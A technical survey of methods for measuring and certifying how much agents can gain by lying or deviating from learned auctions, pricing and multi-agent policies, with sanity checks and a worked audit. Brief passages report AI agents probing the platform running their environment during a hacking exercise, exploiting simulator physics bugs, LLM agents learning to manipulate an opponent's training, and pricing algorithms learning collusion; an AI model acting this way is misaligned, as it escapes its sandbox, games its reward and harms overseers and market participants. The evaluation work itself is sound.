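The shares apply to a fairly basic search, which took 1,000 steps and apparently started only from the honest report. ALGnet's search used 300 starting points and came within 0.00001 of the result of an exhaustive grid search on two items. Sparsemax also has flat regions that softmax lacks, so gradient search may work better on an ordinary RegretNet.

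Each certificate from the solver covers only one profile. Regret was usually below 1 percent of the largest possible payoff, which is 2, but with two bidders it reached about 0.1 on a few profiles. Bounding the expected ex-post gain therefore requires an allowance for sampling error. For the network with an average certified regret of 0.013, Hoeffding's inequality adds 0.077 for 1,000 profiles, giving an upper limit of 0.09 with 95 percent confidence. Reducing the margin to 0.01 takes about 59,900 profiles. At 5.8 seconds per profile, solving them for one bidder takes about four days.

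Exact certificates are still valuable because even a very large sample cannot give an upper limit without them. Pieroth and Sandholm point out that the statistical guarantee in the original RegretNet paper assumes an exact regret for every sampled profile, which gradient search does not provide.

### Grids for single-stage auctions

An integer program that finds an interim gain exactly would need a copy of the network for every sampled profile of rivals, so evaluators usually use grids.

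Kohring and colleagues use the simplest version, an evenly spaced grid of bids. They describe the largest loss found on the grid as an upper limit on the average interim gain, but this limit is not guaranteed because the grid may miss the best bid.

Bosshard and colleagues prove a limit that covers all types between the grid points, without assuming anything about how the auction chooses winners and prices. Take a bidder with value v for a single bundle of goods, whose rivals' values are independent of v. The expected payoff from a fixed bid b is

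v × (probability of winning with b) − (expected payment with b).

This is a straight line in v. The best-response payoff is the highest of all these lines at each v, so it is convex and, between two grid points, never rises above the straight line joining its values there. If the bidder makes the same bid throughout the interval, their actual payoff is a straight line too. The gap between two straight lines is largest at one end, so the evaluator needs to check only the ends.

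In a first-price auction, suppose a bidder with any value v from 0.6 up to 0.8 bids 0.6 against a rival who bids its true value, which is uniform between 0 and 1. As v rises across the interval, the bidder's expected payoff rises from 0 to 0.12, and the best-response payoff, v²/4, rises from 0.09 to 0.16. The gain from deviating therefore falls steadily from 0.09 to 0.04, so it never exceeds 0.09.

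This limit applies to a bidder who rounds their value down to the nearest grid point, so it can be lower than what an exactly honest bidder could gain. An exactly honest bidder with value 0.79 could gain 0.156. Over the whole range of values, a grid spacing of 0.2 gives a limit of 0.16, while an honest bidder can gain up to 0.25. With a spacing of 0.01, the limit is 0.245. An evaluator testing honesty should therefore use a fine grid and state that the limit is for the rounded strategy.

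Bosshard and colleagues tested the method on eight auctions with two goods and three bidders. Two bidders wanted one good each, and the third wanted both. The candidate strategies came from an equilibrium-finding algorithm, so the true gains were very small. The largest gain at any grid point gave a lower bound, which hardly changed as the grid became finer. The upper bound fell steadily until it was very close to the lower bound with 512 points and equal to it, within the computer's rounding error, with 8,192.

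This agreement shows that the grid of values was fine enough, but both bounds use the same calculated best responses. Each calculation averages over 20,000 simulated auctions and searches locally, starting from the bidder's current bid. If the search misses a much better bid elsewhere, both bounds can be too low and still agree. Pieroth and Sandholm note that the theory behind the upper bound does not account for errors from sampling or from this search.

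Their own guarantee includes both sampling error and grid error, so it gives a true but loose upper bound for a finite sample.

The convexity argument fails when types are correlated, because the chance of winning with a given bid then depends on the bidder's own value. For such auctions, Bosshard and colleagues report the largest gain on a dense grid of values, which is only a lower bound on the largest gain over all values. They had never seen the gain differ greatly between neighbouring values, but they describe how correlation could cause this.

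### Working backwards through several stages

When a game has several stages, the deviator can use what it learns in one stage to choose its action in the next. *Equilibrium Computation in Multi-Stage Auctions and Contests* (Pieroth, Kohring and Bichler, 2023) gives a method for checking policies in such games when both the actions and the observations (called "signals" in the paper) are continuous.

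Consider two items sold one after the other, with three bidders who each want one item. To check one bidder's policy, the method

1. divides the possible signals at each stage into cells, and allows only a finite grid of bids
2. simulates many starting states, with the other bidders following their frozen policies
3. copies each simulation at every stage, once for each bid the deviator could make, and records which cell the deviator's signal falls into
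4. finds the bid with the highest average payoff in each cell of the last stage
5. moves back one stage and does the same, assuming the deviator will make the chosen bids later
6. subtracts the estimated payoff of the policy being checked from the payoff of this best plan.

The standard grid has 64 points per dimension, and the paper's settings use about 2 million and 8 million starting states. With 64 bids and two stages, each starting state leads to 4,096 complete games, so 2 million starting states lead to about 8.6 billion games.

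The method comes with a convergence theorem. Its main condition is *Lipschitz continuity*, which means that changing an input by some amount changes the output by at most a constant times that amount. The other agents' policies, the signals and the probabilities of random events must all satisfy it. Payoffs must be continuous, and signals and actions must have bounded ranges. If D is the fineness of the grid and M is the number of starting states, then

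lim (D → ∞) lim (M → ∞) estimate ≥ the largest gain from any deterministic, Lipschitz continuous deviation.

The theorem gives no guarantee about the estimate for any finite D and M, so the reported estimate is not itself an upper bound. With a fixed grid and unlimited simulation, it would be a lower bound, because it would equal the true gain of the best plan on the grid, which an agent could actually follow. With limited simulation, the method chooses and scores bids on the same simulations, so selection bias pushes the estimate up. Scoring the plan on held-out profiles would give a proper lower bound.

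Pieroth and colleagues observed both errors in the two-item auction, where the other bidders played a known equilibrium and the true gain was zero. The method greatly overestimated the gain when it used few simulations. With many simulations and a coarse grid, the estimate became negative because the best plan on the grid did worse than the policy being checked.

They also used the method on policies trained with PPO in games with known equilibria. The table's second column shows how much the learned policy loses by not playing a best response when the others follow the exact equilibrium. The third shows the method's estimate of this loss when the others follow their own learned policies. The two values should be close if those policies are close to equilibrium.

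| Game | Loss against the exact equilibrium | Method's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| First-price auctions, two stages | 0.0000 | 0.0003 |
| First-price auctions, four stages | 0.0000 | −0.0016 |
| Second-price auctions, four stages | 0.0000 | 0.0039 |
| Price competition, first firm | 0.0001 | 0.0008 |
| Price competition, second firm | 0.0435 | −0.0031 |

The last row shows that the estimate is not an upper bound. In this game, the second firm sees the first firm's price before setting its own, and wins the market if it matches or undercuts that price. Its policy loses 0.0435, about 2 percent of its equilibrium payoff, but the method finds no profitable deviation. The grid is probably the cause, because the best response is often to match the first firm's price exactly, while a plan on the grid must use one price for a whole cell and therefore undercut by more than necessary.

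Pieroth and colleagues use an example to show why the theorem needs its continuity condition. A leader chooses a number, and a follower rewards the leader with 1 if the number is exactly √2 and with −1 otherwise. No matter how many times the grid's spacing is halved, the grid never contains √2, so the estimated best payoff stays at −1. If the follower's response changed gradually, numbers near √2 would also get a reward above −1, and a fine enough grid would include some of them.

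Auctions break the conditions too, because the payoff jumps when the winner changes. Pieroth and colleagues rely on their tests in these cases, and suggest smoothing the auction as an alternative. Kohring and colleagues prove that an approximate equilibrium of their smoothed auction is also an approximate equilibrium of the original. An evaluator who smooths the auction has to add the resulting error to any upper limit on the gain.

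### The cost for deep policies

Computation grows exponentially with the number of stages. Pieroth and colleagues report about two minutes for two-stage games and five hours for a similar four-stage game on a single graphics processor. To fit the four-stage auction into memory, they had to reduce the grid from 64 points to 16, which gives 65,536 bid sequences per starting state instead of 16.8 million. A driver who makes 50 decisions with five options each has about 10³⁵ possible sequences of choices.

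Extra dimensions are just as costly. With 64 grid values per item, a ten-item auction has about 10¹⁸ possible bids in a single stage.

Neural-network policies usually satisfy the Lipschitz condition, but the constant can be enormous. In the theorem's proof, the effect of a small early change can grow by a constant factor at every later stage. An effect that doubles at each of 50 stages ends up about 10¹⁵ times as large. An explicit upper limit based on such a constant would be useless at any practical grid spacing.

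Integer programs take longer to solve as the number of items rises. Curry and colleagues report average solving times of 5 seconds for three bidders and two items, and 72 seconds for three bidders and three items. Adding bidders affects the time less, because only one of them lies. However, the auction with two bidders and three items took 161 seconds, and Curry and colleagues could not explain why. Their networks had only one or two shared layers of 128 units.

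For policies that act over time, the program would need a new copy of each agent's network at every step. If 29 other drivers each make three decisions using a network with 128 hidden units, their policies alone need up to 11,136 variables like δ. The simulator would also have to be piecewise linear.

When exact optimisation takes too much computation, an evaluator can assume that the deviator knows every type and random event in advance. This makes the problem easier because the evaluator only has to find the best report and sequence of actions for each profile and seed, rather than a policy that reacts to observations. No real deviator can do better on average, so the average of the maximum gains across profiles and seeds is an upper bound on the true gain, apart from sampling error.

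This works well when there are few decisions. In ReMBo's lane-changing game, a driver makes one of two reports and three lane choices, which gives 16 combinations. The evaluator could simulate all 16 for every driver, even with 30 drivers. The bound is loose when much of the benefit comes from foresight. A driver who knows where every accident will happen can save far more time than one who only lies about their destination.

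### Combining lower and upper limits

If a search finds a deviation with a gain of at least L and a verification method proves that no deviation gains more than U, the violation is between L and U. Both limits usually come from samples. If each has a 2.5 percent chance of being wrong, both are correct with at least 95 percent probability.

Suppose a designer will accept a violation of up to 0.05. If U is 0.03, the mechanism passes, even if the search was poor. If L is 0.08, it fails, no matter how loose U is. If L is 0.01 and U is 0.38, the test is inconclusive. The midpoint of 0.195 is not an estimate of the violation, because nothing makes the middle of the range more likely than either end.

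A wide range between the lower limit L and the upper limit U can mean that the search missed a good deviation or that U is too loose. If a specific deviation produced U, the evaluator can learn more about the cause by playing it. An integer program returns its best lie, so running the network on that lie gives a lower limit that matches the upper one on that profile. If U comes from a grid, the evaluator can halve the spacing, and a sharp fall in U means that much of the range came from the grid. If a new kind of search raises L, the earlier search was too weak.

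In the first-price auction with honest bidders, a good search would find nearly all of the true worst-type gain of 0.25. The sampling guarantee's upper limit would still be about 0.38, and more searching could not close the gap because it comes from the guarantee being conservative.

The lower and upper bounds must also apply to the same measure of gain. In the auction where the winner pays half their report, suppose an evaluator searched for the average interim gain but certified the expected ex-post gain. The resulting range would be 0 to 0.125, even though both calculations were exact.

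Sometimes the range of possible payoffs alone gives an upper limit on the gain, as it did for the deviator that beat KataGo. For Timbers and colleagues' chess deviator, which found no way to win, the same reasoning shows only that the possible gain is between 0 and about 50 percentage points.

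## What a test against fixed policies leaves out

Even an exactly measured violation holds only for the policies the evaluator froze. If the other agents keep learning after release, a deviation also changes what they learn. Those changes can eliminate the gain, or create one that no test against fixed policies would find.

In *On the Fragility of Efficiency*, Shah and Marden (2026) analyse a two-player game that shows how a gain can disappear. Player 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

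| Player 1's action | Player 2 plays A | Player 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.8 |
| B | 0.8, 0 | 0.2, 0.2 |

Both players run a learning algorithm designed to maximise their total payoff, and both learn to play A. If the evaluator then freezes player 2's policy, player 1 gains 0.3 by switching to B. But if player 2 keeps learning while player 1 always plays B, player 2 will also move to B, because it then gets 0.2 from B and 0 from A. Player 1 then gets 0.2, which is 0.3 less than it got by following the algorithm.

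### Changing what the others learn

A deviator can also profit from the other side's learning. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) describes a game between a learner and a "leader" who knows how the learner works. The learner plays whichever action would have earned the most in total so far. The leader's payoff comes first in each pair. Hartline leaves one small payoff general, and here it is 0.1.

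| Leader's action | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Middle | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

In a 1,000-round game, the leader plays Up for the first 500 rounds. Left would have earned 50 in that time, more than either alternative, so the learner plays Left. The leader then switches to Down, and Left starts to lose 1 per round. After 50 more rounds, Left's total is back to zero and the learner moves to Right. Middle would now be better, but its total is −450 and catches up only at the end of the game. The leader therefore earns 2 in each of the last 450 rounds, an average of 0.9 per round over the whole game.

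An evaluator who froze the learner during the first 500 rounds would find no violation, because the leader gets 0 from either action when the learner plays Left.

The *Stackelberg value* is the most the leader can earn by committing to one, possibly random, strategy and letting the other side best respond. In this game, this value is zero. Hartline calls a learning algorithm manipulable if, in some game, a leader can keep earning more than this value per round no matter how long the game lasts. Many standard algorithms are manipulable because they give old rounds as much weight as recent ones.

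A learner can resist by keeping a separate tally for each action, covering only the rounds in which it played that action. After it moves to Right, the tally for Right immediately shows that Middle would earn more, so the learner switches to Middle and the leader gets −2. Such a learner has low *swap regret*, which means that it could not have earned much more by replacing one action with another every time it played the first. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (2019) proves that a learner with vanishing swap regret holds the leader to the Stackelberg value in the long run. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves that every algorithm without low swap regret can be manipulated in some game. Games with private types or several stages need stronger conditions, so low swap regret alone would not protect most learned mechanisms.

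Manipulation does not always hurt the learner. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (2024) cites contract settings in which both sides earn more when the learner uses a manipulable algorithm.

Language models can learn to exploit another model's training. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained two small models on a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game with the same structure as Shah and Marden's. When each model treated the other as fixed, both learned to defect and earned 1 per round. The researchers then updated one model only after every five episodes, while its opponent updated after each one. The slower model's training therefore rewarded it for actions that changed how its opponent played later. It earned 3.96 per round, while its opponent earned 0.10. Against a frozen opponent that always defects, it could have earned at most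 1 per round, the same as by defecting.

An evaluator can measure this kind of gain by fixing the other agents' learning rule and letting their policies change. Each of the deviator's episodes must then span many of the others' updates, which takes much more computation. The result also depends on the learning rule, which the evaluator may not know. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) trains its deviating learner against a population of opponents, so the learner depends less on any one opponent.

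### Changing one's own learning algorithm

When people delegate their decisions to learning algorithms, a person can deviate by switching to a different algorithm or by giving false information to the one they were assigned. The gain is their long-run payoff from deviating minus their long-run payoff from using the assigned algorithm honestly. In both cases, everyone else's algorithms keep learning.

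Shah and Marden prove that this incentive is unavoidable for a broad class of algorithms. An algorithm is *completely uncoupled* if it uses only the player's own past actions and payoffs. For any such algorithm that always leads the players to the highest total payoff, there is a game in which some player gains by switching to another completely uncoupled algorithm. (The result covers games in which any group of players can affect the payoff of someone outside the group.)

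The proof uses the two-player game above. Player 1 keeps the assigned algorithm but changes the payoffs it receives. A payoff of 0 stays the same, 0.2 becomes 0.01, 0.5 becomes 0.02, and 0.8 becomes 0.9. Neither algorithm can detect the change, so the players end up wherever the total of player 2's real payoff and player 1's altered payoff is highest:

| Actions of players 1 and 2 | Player 1's altered payoff | Player 2's payoff | Total |
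|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.52 |
| A, B | 0 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| B, A | 0.9 | 0 | 0.90 |
| B, B | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.21 |

Player 1 therefore ends up playing B against A and gets 0.8 instead of 0.5. It keeps the 0.3 gain that it would have lost by always playing B.

In the algorithm that Shah and Marden study, a dissatisfied player chooses actions at random. This changes the other player's payoffs and usually makes that player dissatisfied too. With the altered payoffs, player 1 is rarely satisfied with anything except 0.8, so it keeps disrupting the other outcomes. The theorem does not establish how common such games are or how long the deviator would have to wait for its gain.

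In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) study users who misstate their preferences or costs to their own learning agents. In one example, two firms report their production costs to agents that decide how much to produce. The price is 1 minus total output, and the true cost is 0.5 per unit. If both firms report this cost, each agent learns to produce 1/6 and each firm earns 0.0278.

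If firm 1 claims a cost of 0.375, its agent produces 1/4. The other agent learns to cut its output to 1/8, which keeps the price up, and firm 1 earns 0.0313. A test that fixed the other agent's output at 1/6 would miss this gain, because producing 1/4 would then earn firm 1 only 0.0208, and its best output would still be 1/6.

Firm 1 would still have this incentive if its rival used an algorithm with low swap regret, because 0.0313 is firm 1's Stackelberg value. If both firms misreport, each claims a cost of 0.4 in equilibrium and earns 0.02, less than if both had been honest.

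Learning agents can reverse the usual incentives in auctions. Kolumbus and Nisan report that users gain by misreporting to their agents in repeated second-price auctions, where honesty is optimal for someone who bids directly. In repeated first-price auctions, they find that users prefer to report honestly to their agents.

Kumar, Schneider and Sivan (2024), in *Strategically-Robust Learning Algorithms for Bidding in First-Price Auctions*, cite earlier work that seems to contradict the second finding by showing that buyers can gain by misreporting to many standard bidding algorithms, and that sellers can exploit the same algorithms by gradually lowering the minimum price. The results may disagree because Kolumbus and Nisan give each user one fixed type, while Kumar and colleagues draw a new value for the buyer in every auction.

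Kumar and colleagues propose an algorithm that resists both kinds of manipulation. After each auction, it raises the probability of the lowest bid that would have won and lowers the probability of higher bids. If this takes the probabilities outside their allowed range, it moves them to the nearest allowed values and starts the next update from there. A similar but manipulable algorithm keeps the full sum of its past adjustments, so old auctions still influence its bids.

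Over T auctions, a buyer's total gain from misreporting to the new algorithm is at most a constant times √T, so the limit on the average gain per auction falls tenfold when the number of auctions rises a hundredfold. When several buyers are learning, Kumar and colleagues state the guarantee "in hindsight", which seems to mean that the gain is measured against the bids the rivals actually made. If so, the guarantee does not rule out a gain like firm 1's, which comes from changing what the rival does.

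### Reactions, horizon and memory

A frozen policy can still respond to a deviation if it takes past actions as inputs. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano et al. trained pairs of pricing algorithms that choose among 15 prices after seeing both firms' previous prices. The algorithms settled on prices well above the competitive level. Calvano et al. then forced one algorithm to undercut the other for one period and let both follow their learned policies afterwards. The rival cut its price in response, which made the deviation unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases. The deviator typically lost 3 to 4 percent of its discounted profits, which give less weight to later periods.

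Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the test on 1,024 pairs with learning switched off. On average, the price cut gained 0.035 in the first period and lost 0.208 afterwards, and it was unprofitable in 92 percent of pairs. They then computed the exact best response to each frozen rival over the whole game, which earned 17.5 percent more than the learned policy. Searching over complete plans therefore reveals a large gain that testing only the price cut misses.

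Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained most pairs for a fixed number of steps, but they trained five until behaviour was stable, as Calvano et al. had done. The average gain in those five was 10.4 percent. Calvano et al. had concluded that there was very little scope for exploiting the trained algorithms "no matter how smart the opponent is". As Lopes de Moraes and De Losso read it, the measure behind that conclusion covers only one-step changes, so it would miss a plan that takes several steps to produce a gain.

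The result can also depend on when the evaluator freezes the policies. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) tested one-period price cuts at several points in the training of a different pricing algorithm. For most of the training, more than half of the cuts were profitable, but the gains were at most about 1 percent.

Giving the deviator too little memory can hide a gain, just as too short a horizon can. One example uses the version of Chicken played by Guresti and colleagues' agents, with a risk-averse player whose frozen opponent repeats the sequence Dare, Dare, Chicken. The player's assigned policy is always to give way, which earns 1, 1 and 2, an average of 1.33 per round. A deviator that remembers the last two rounds knows when the opponent is about to give way. It can dare only then and earn 1, 1 and 3, an average of 1.67. A deviator that remembers only one round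 can't tell the first Dare from the second and does no better than the assigned policy.

The same problem arises across episodes. If a test treats every car trip as a new episode, it can't detect a lie that makes the navigation service give the driver better directions on a later trip.

### Several deviators at once

A mechanism can be truthful for each agent alone and still reward a group for lying. Suppose two bidders in a second-price auction value the item at 1 and 0.8. Neither can gain by lying alone. Honest bidding gives the first bidder a payoff of 0.2 and the second nothing. If the second agrees to bid zero, the first wins for free and can pay the second 0.3 afterwards. Their payoffs rise to 0.7 and 0.3, and the seller loses 0.8.

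In Shah and Marden's game, a group can gain without such payments. When both players play B, either would lose by switching to A alone, but if they switch together, each player's payoff rises from 0.2 to 0.5.

An evaluator can search for joint deviations by training one deviator to control several agents. Maximising their total payoff makes sense if they can pay each other. Otherwise, the evaluator should count a joint deviation as profitable only if every member of the group gains. Testing every group is usually infeasible, since 30 drivers can form 435 pairs and more than a billion groups of two or more. The evaluator can start with agents that could easily coordinate, such as several accounts belonging to one person.

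### When the simulator is wrong

A simulator can have the wrong rules as well as the wrong prior. Suppose it models a sealed-bid first-price auction, but the real software lets a bidder see the rival's bid before the deadline. In the earlier example with two honest bidders, the average gain from lying would be 0.167 instead of the simulated 0.083. An error can also make the gain look too large, for example if a simulated driver saves four minutes by using a street that is closed in reality.

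The agents in the simulator may also differ from those the system encounters after deployment. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired frozen pricing algorithms from separate training runs. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price, the average price fell from 0.669 with the original partners to 0.134 with new ones. The gain from deviating against a training partner may therefore poorly predict the gain against a competitor's algorithm.

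Changes in the environment can also make deviations more attractive. When Calvano et al. trained their algorithms in a market that one firm entered and left at random, punishments for undercutting were mild, and deviations were profitable in a sizable fraction of cases. An evaluator who simulated only a fixed set of firms would have missed these profitable deviations.

### The case for fixed policies

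Testing against fixed policies matches the standard definition of equilibrium, which also holds the other agents' strategies fixed. If an agent can gain by deviating while the other agents' policies stay fixed, the policies are not in equilibrium, even if the other agents would later adapt to the deviation.

A test against fixed policies is also easy to reproduce. Anyone with the same policies, simulator and random seeds can replay the deviation and get the same gain. If the other agents keep learning, the gain also depends on their learning rates, what they learned earlier and how long the test runs.

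Many systems do not learn after release, so agents in them will face the frozen policies. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso argue that this is the relevant case for pricing algorithms trained offline. When Calvano et al. gave trained algorithms new partners and let them keep learning, the algorithms' profits fell sharply and took tens of thousands of periods to recover. In a real market, firms would bear those losses while the algorithms adapted.

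When designers retrain a system regularly, a test against fixed policies measures what an agent can gain before the next update. If a navigation service updates once a week, a driver who finds a lie that saves four minutes can use it all week. The evaluator has to simulate the retraining as well to find out whether drivers can profit by influencing the update.

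## Checking an estimate and reporting it

A small estimated gain can mean that a mechanism is nearly truthful or that the search for profitable deviations was weak. In the first-price auction with honest bidders, the average interim gain is 0.083. Suppose an evaluator tests this auction with a deviator that can only shade every bid by 10 percent. A bidder with value v bids 0.9v, wins with probability 0.9v and keeps 0.1v, for an expected payoff of 0.09v². The average over all values is 0.03, so this deviator misses almost two thirds of the available gain. With 10,000 held-out profiles, the 95 percent interval is 0.030 ± 0.0007. Using a million profiles narrows the interval to 0.030 ± 0.00007, which is still far below 0.083.

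*Price Manipulability in First-Price Auctions* (2022) describes a metric of this type, which compares a bidder's expected payoffs when all bids rise or fall by one common factor. The metric can show that shading raises a bidder's expected payoff, but it measures the largest gain only if the evaluator also searches over the factor and the best lie is proportional to the value. The best lie is proportional here because the best bid is v/2. If low-value bidders should bid honestly and high-value bidders should shade, no common factor recovers the full gain.

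### Systems with a known violation

Before testing the target, the evaluator can run the full procedure on systems whose violation is known. The first-price auction should give 0.083 and a second-price auction should give zero. A first-price result well below 0.083 shows that the search is weak. A second-price result that exceeds zero by more than sampling error points to a fault such as selection bias or a payoff computed from the wrong type. If the evaluator scores lies and honest bids against the same rival bids, no lie can beat the honest bid in any single second-price auction, so even a tiny positive average reveals an error.

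Testing on the second-price auction cannot reveal every fault. If a programming mistake lets the deviator see the rival's value, the deviator still gains nothing, because honesty is always optimal in that auction. The auction in which the winner pays half their report is a better test for such leaks. Its interim gain is zero, but a deviator that sees the rival's value can gain up to 0.125.

These controls should also be about as hard to search as the target, because a search that works on a small auction can fail on a larger one. Ten separate first-price auctions with additive values have a known gain of 10/12 (about 0.83) and require the deviator to choose ten bids. For a system that assigns policies, the evaluator can use the Chicken example, where player 2 gains 0.75 by lying and disobeying. A deviator that finds only 0.5 has probably learned to lie but not to disobey.

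Some multi-stage auctions also have known solutions. Pieroth and colleagues use one in which three bidders compete for two items sold one after the other in first-price auctions. In equilibrium, each bidder bids a third of their value for the first item, and the two who remain bid half their value for the second. A deviator playing against these bids should find no gain over making the same bids itself.

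A deviator can recover a larger share of the gain in one control than in another, so each share is worth reporting separately. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) reports a poker program's winnings against each simple opponent as a share of the exact maximum.

### Planting a violation in the target

A search that works on a textbook auction may fail on a neural network. The evaluator can therefore modify the target so that a particular lie is profitable, then check whether the search finds it. For example, the evaluator could refund part of the payment to anyone who bids within a certain range. The evaluator can measure the gain from that lie by playing it directly, and a good search should find a gain at least that large.

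In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022), Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues applied this idea to image classifiers designed to resist small, deliberate changes to their inputs. For each of 13 published defences, they built a modified classifier that was certain to have a weakness near each test image, then ran the attack from the original evaluation. Eleven of the 13 attacks failed to find the planted weakness reliably.

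One attack found the planted weakness only 4 percent of the time because a bug let part of the network change during the test when it should have stayed frozen. Zimmermann and colleagues fixed the bug and raised the number of search steps from 20 to 75. The attack then found the weakness every time, and the real classifier's accuracy under attack fell from 60 percent to at most 1 percent.

Another defence combined a classifier with a detector that rejects suspicious images, but the attack originally used to test it ignored the detector. An evaluator of a navigation service would make a similar mistake by searching only over false destinations, because drivers can also leave the assigned route. To test for this mistake, the evaluator can plant a reward that a driver gets only by reporting the stadium and then leaving the route, and check whether the search finds it.

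The planted lie must be neither too easy nor too hard to find. Suppose a ten-item auction gives a refund when all ten bids are between 0.4 and 0.7. A random report qualifies about six times in a million, so a search of 1,000 random reports has only a 0.6 percent chance of finding the refund. A gradient search has no slope to follow if the refund starts abruptly at the edge of that range, but it does if the refund grows gradually. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with a very hard version and making it easier until the search succeeds, then checking that random search with the same number of trials does much worse.

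A poor search can pass this test, as two of the 13 flawed evaluations did. In one, the planted weakness was so easy to find that random search found it more than 75 percent of the time. In the other, the attack worked but the evaluators had given it the wrong goal, a mistake that the modified classifier could not expose. A deviation that the search has already found remains valid even if the search fails the test. Four improved attacks failed it and still broke the real defences.

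### More effort and different deviators

The next step is to increase the search effort until the gain, measured on profiles that the search did not use, stops rising. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) suggests checking that doubling the number of search steps does not produce a stronger attack. If the gain is still rising, the search stopped too early.

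A plateau shows only that continuing the same search does not help. The deviator that always shades by 10 percent is on a plateau from the start, because it has nothing to learn. Restarts can also fail in the same way, as when Timbers and colleagues repeated their failed chess search and got similar results.

Deviators that search in different ways are less likely to miss the same profitable deviations. For an auction, the evaluator might combine gradient ascent, a gradient-free method, and a few handwritten lies. Carlini and colleagues point out that nearly identical attacks add little, and that a gradient-free method should rarely beat one that uses gradients. When it does, the gradients are probably misleading. The search is also poor if the measured gain falls when the deviator gets more options, as with local best response in poker.

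The evaluator can also combine deviators by choosing the best lie among them for each type profile. Suppose two deviators each gain 0.04 on a different half of the profiles and nothing on the other half. Each averages 0.02, but the combination averages 0.04. This method is valid for an expected ex-post gain. For an interim gain, the choice must depend only on the deviator's own type.

The evaluator should score the best deviator on profiles that were not used to choose it, although skipping this step does little harm when there are few deviators and many games. *NashDreamer* (Holeček and Lisý, 2026) trains ten deviators for each player, scores each over 100,000 games and keeps the highest score. If payoffs are between −1 and 1, selection bias adds at most about 0.005 per player, on average, to the paper's NashConv estimates, which range from 0.17 to 1.44.

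### Replaying the winning deviation

A large gain may come from a fault in the simulator. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an experiment in which two teams of agents learned to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world. The hiders first found that they could run away forever. After the researchers fixed this, the seekers learned to get past the hiders' forts by surfing on boxes, which the physics engine should not have allowed. An evaluator who fixes one bug should repeat the search, because the deviator may find another.

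Reading the code is a poor substitute for watching the agents. *Avalon-M1* (2026), which describes training AI agents in many environments, reports that many types of fault were first found in recordings of the agents' behaviour. In 23 of 146 sessions of a hacking exercise, agents probed the platform running the environment.

When replaying the deviation, the evaluator should check that every action is possible in the real system and that the deviator used only information a real agent would have. Removing one part of the deviation at a time shows where the gain comes from. If a driver saves four minutes by both lying and leaving the assigned route, the evaluator can replay the same trips with the lie alone and with the route change alone.

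Replaying a deviator's games can show that its gain depends on the scoring rules. Timbers and colleagues found that their Go deviator won by exploiting how the software scored finished games. Human players would have removed the deviator's stones that were effectively captured but still on the board, and the opponent would have won. The software counted those stones, so the deviator won. The gain is real if the deployed system uses the software's scoring rule, and disappears if it uses the human one.

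### Sources of error

| Source of error | Effect on the estimate | Symptom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak search | Too low | Misses known or planted gains | Search longer and in different ways |
| Restricted deviator | Too low | A more flexible deviator gains more | Allow more reports, actions or memory |
| Selection bias | Too high | Gain falls on new profiles | Score on held-out profiles |
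| Sampling error | Either way | Wide interval | Use more profiles and pair the runs |
| Missed rare types | Usually too low for the worst type | A few types have most of the gain | Sample rare types separately |
| Wrong prior | Either way | Gain changes under another plausible prior | Repeat under several priors |
| Leaked information | Too high | Gain where the interim gain is zero | Restrict the deviator's inputs |
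| Critic error | Either way | Predicted and played gains differ | Play out the deviation |
| Simulator bug | Either way | Replay shows impossible events | Fix the bug and search again |
| Honest play scored differently | Either way | Complying "deviator" has a nonzero gain | Use the same timing and payoffs for both |

### An audit from start to finish

In this invented example, a company has trained a network to auction one item between two bidders, whose values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. An auditor wants to measure the average interim gain. The auditor can submit bids but cannot replay an auction, because the software draws a new rival each time. Honest and deviating bids therefore go into separate auctions, which adds noise.

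The main deviator is a small network that takes the bidder's value and returns a bid. The auditor first tests it on control auctions that also draw a new rival each time. In the first-price auction, it gains 0.075 ± 0.001, or about 90 percent of the true gain of 0.083. In the second-price auction, it gains 0.001 ± 0.002, which is consistent with zero.

The auditor then plants a violation by adding 0.1 to the payoff of anyone who bids between 0.30 and 0.32 in the company's auction. Always bidding 0.31 gains 0.04, and the deviator finds a strategy that gains 0.06. This is a weak check, because one random bid in 50 falls in that range.

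Without the planted reward, the deviator gains 0.012 after 100,000 search auctions, 0.019 after 200,000 and 0.021 after 400,000. The last increase is within the noise. Two of five restarts settle on honest bidding and gain nothing. A second deviator, which tries 50 bids for each of 20 ranges of value, gains 0.014. The auditor chooses the best network, then scores it on 25,000 new auctions and honest bidding on another 25,000. The network gains 0.020 ± 0.004. In the records, it bids honestly at low values and shades its bids at high ones, which a real bidder could also do.

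A bidder who knows only their own value can therefore gain at least about 0.016 by lying. If the 0.001 from the second-price auction were a real bias, the lower bound would be about 0.015.

The auditor should not divide 0.020 by the 90 percent recovery rate and report a violation of 0.022. That rate applies to the first-price auction, where the best lie is simply to bid half the value. In the company's auction, the deviator may recover a very different share of the possible gain. If it found only a fifth, the true figure would be 0.10.

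The result also does not show that the auction is nearly truthful, because the auditor has no upper bound on the average gain. The audit would disprove a promised limit of 0.01, but it could not confirm a limit of 0.05.

### Comparing two systems

If an hour of searching finds a gain from lying of 0.01 in one auction, and 100 hours find 0.02 in another, the first may look more truthful only because its search was shorter. This happened with ALGnet and RegretNet, whose ranking reversed when You et al. used RegretNet's more thorough search on both.

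A fair comparison gives each system the same number of deviators, training time and amount of tuning. *FootsiesGym* (2026), a benchmark based on a fighting game, trains three deviators against each of five policies from every method. Holeček and Lisý also use the same search for every method, and warn that their results can't be compared with results from a different search budget.

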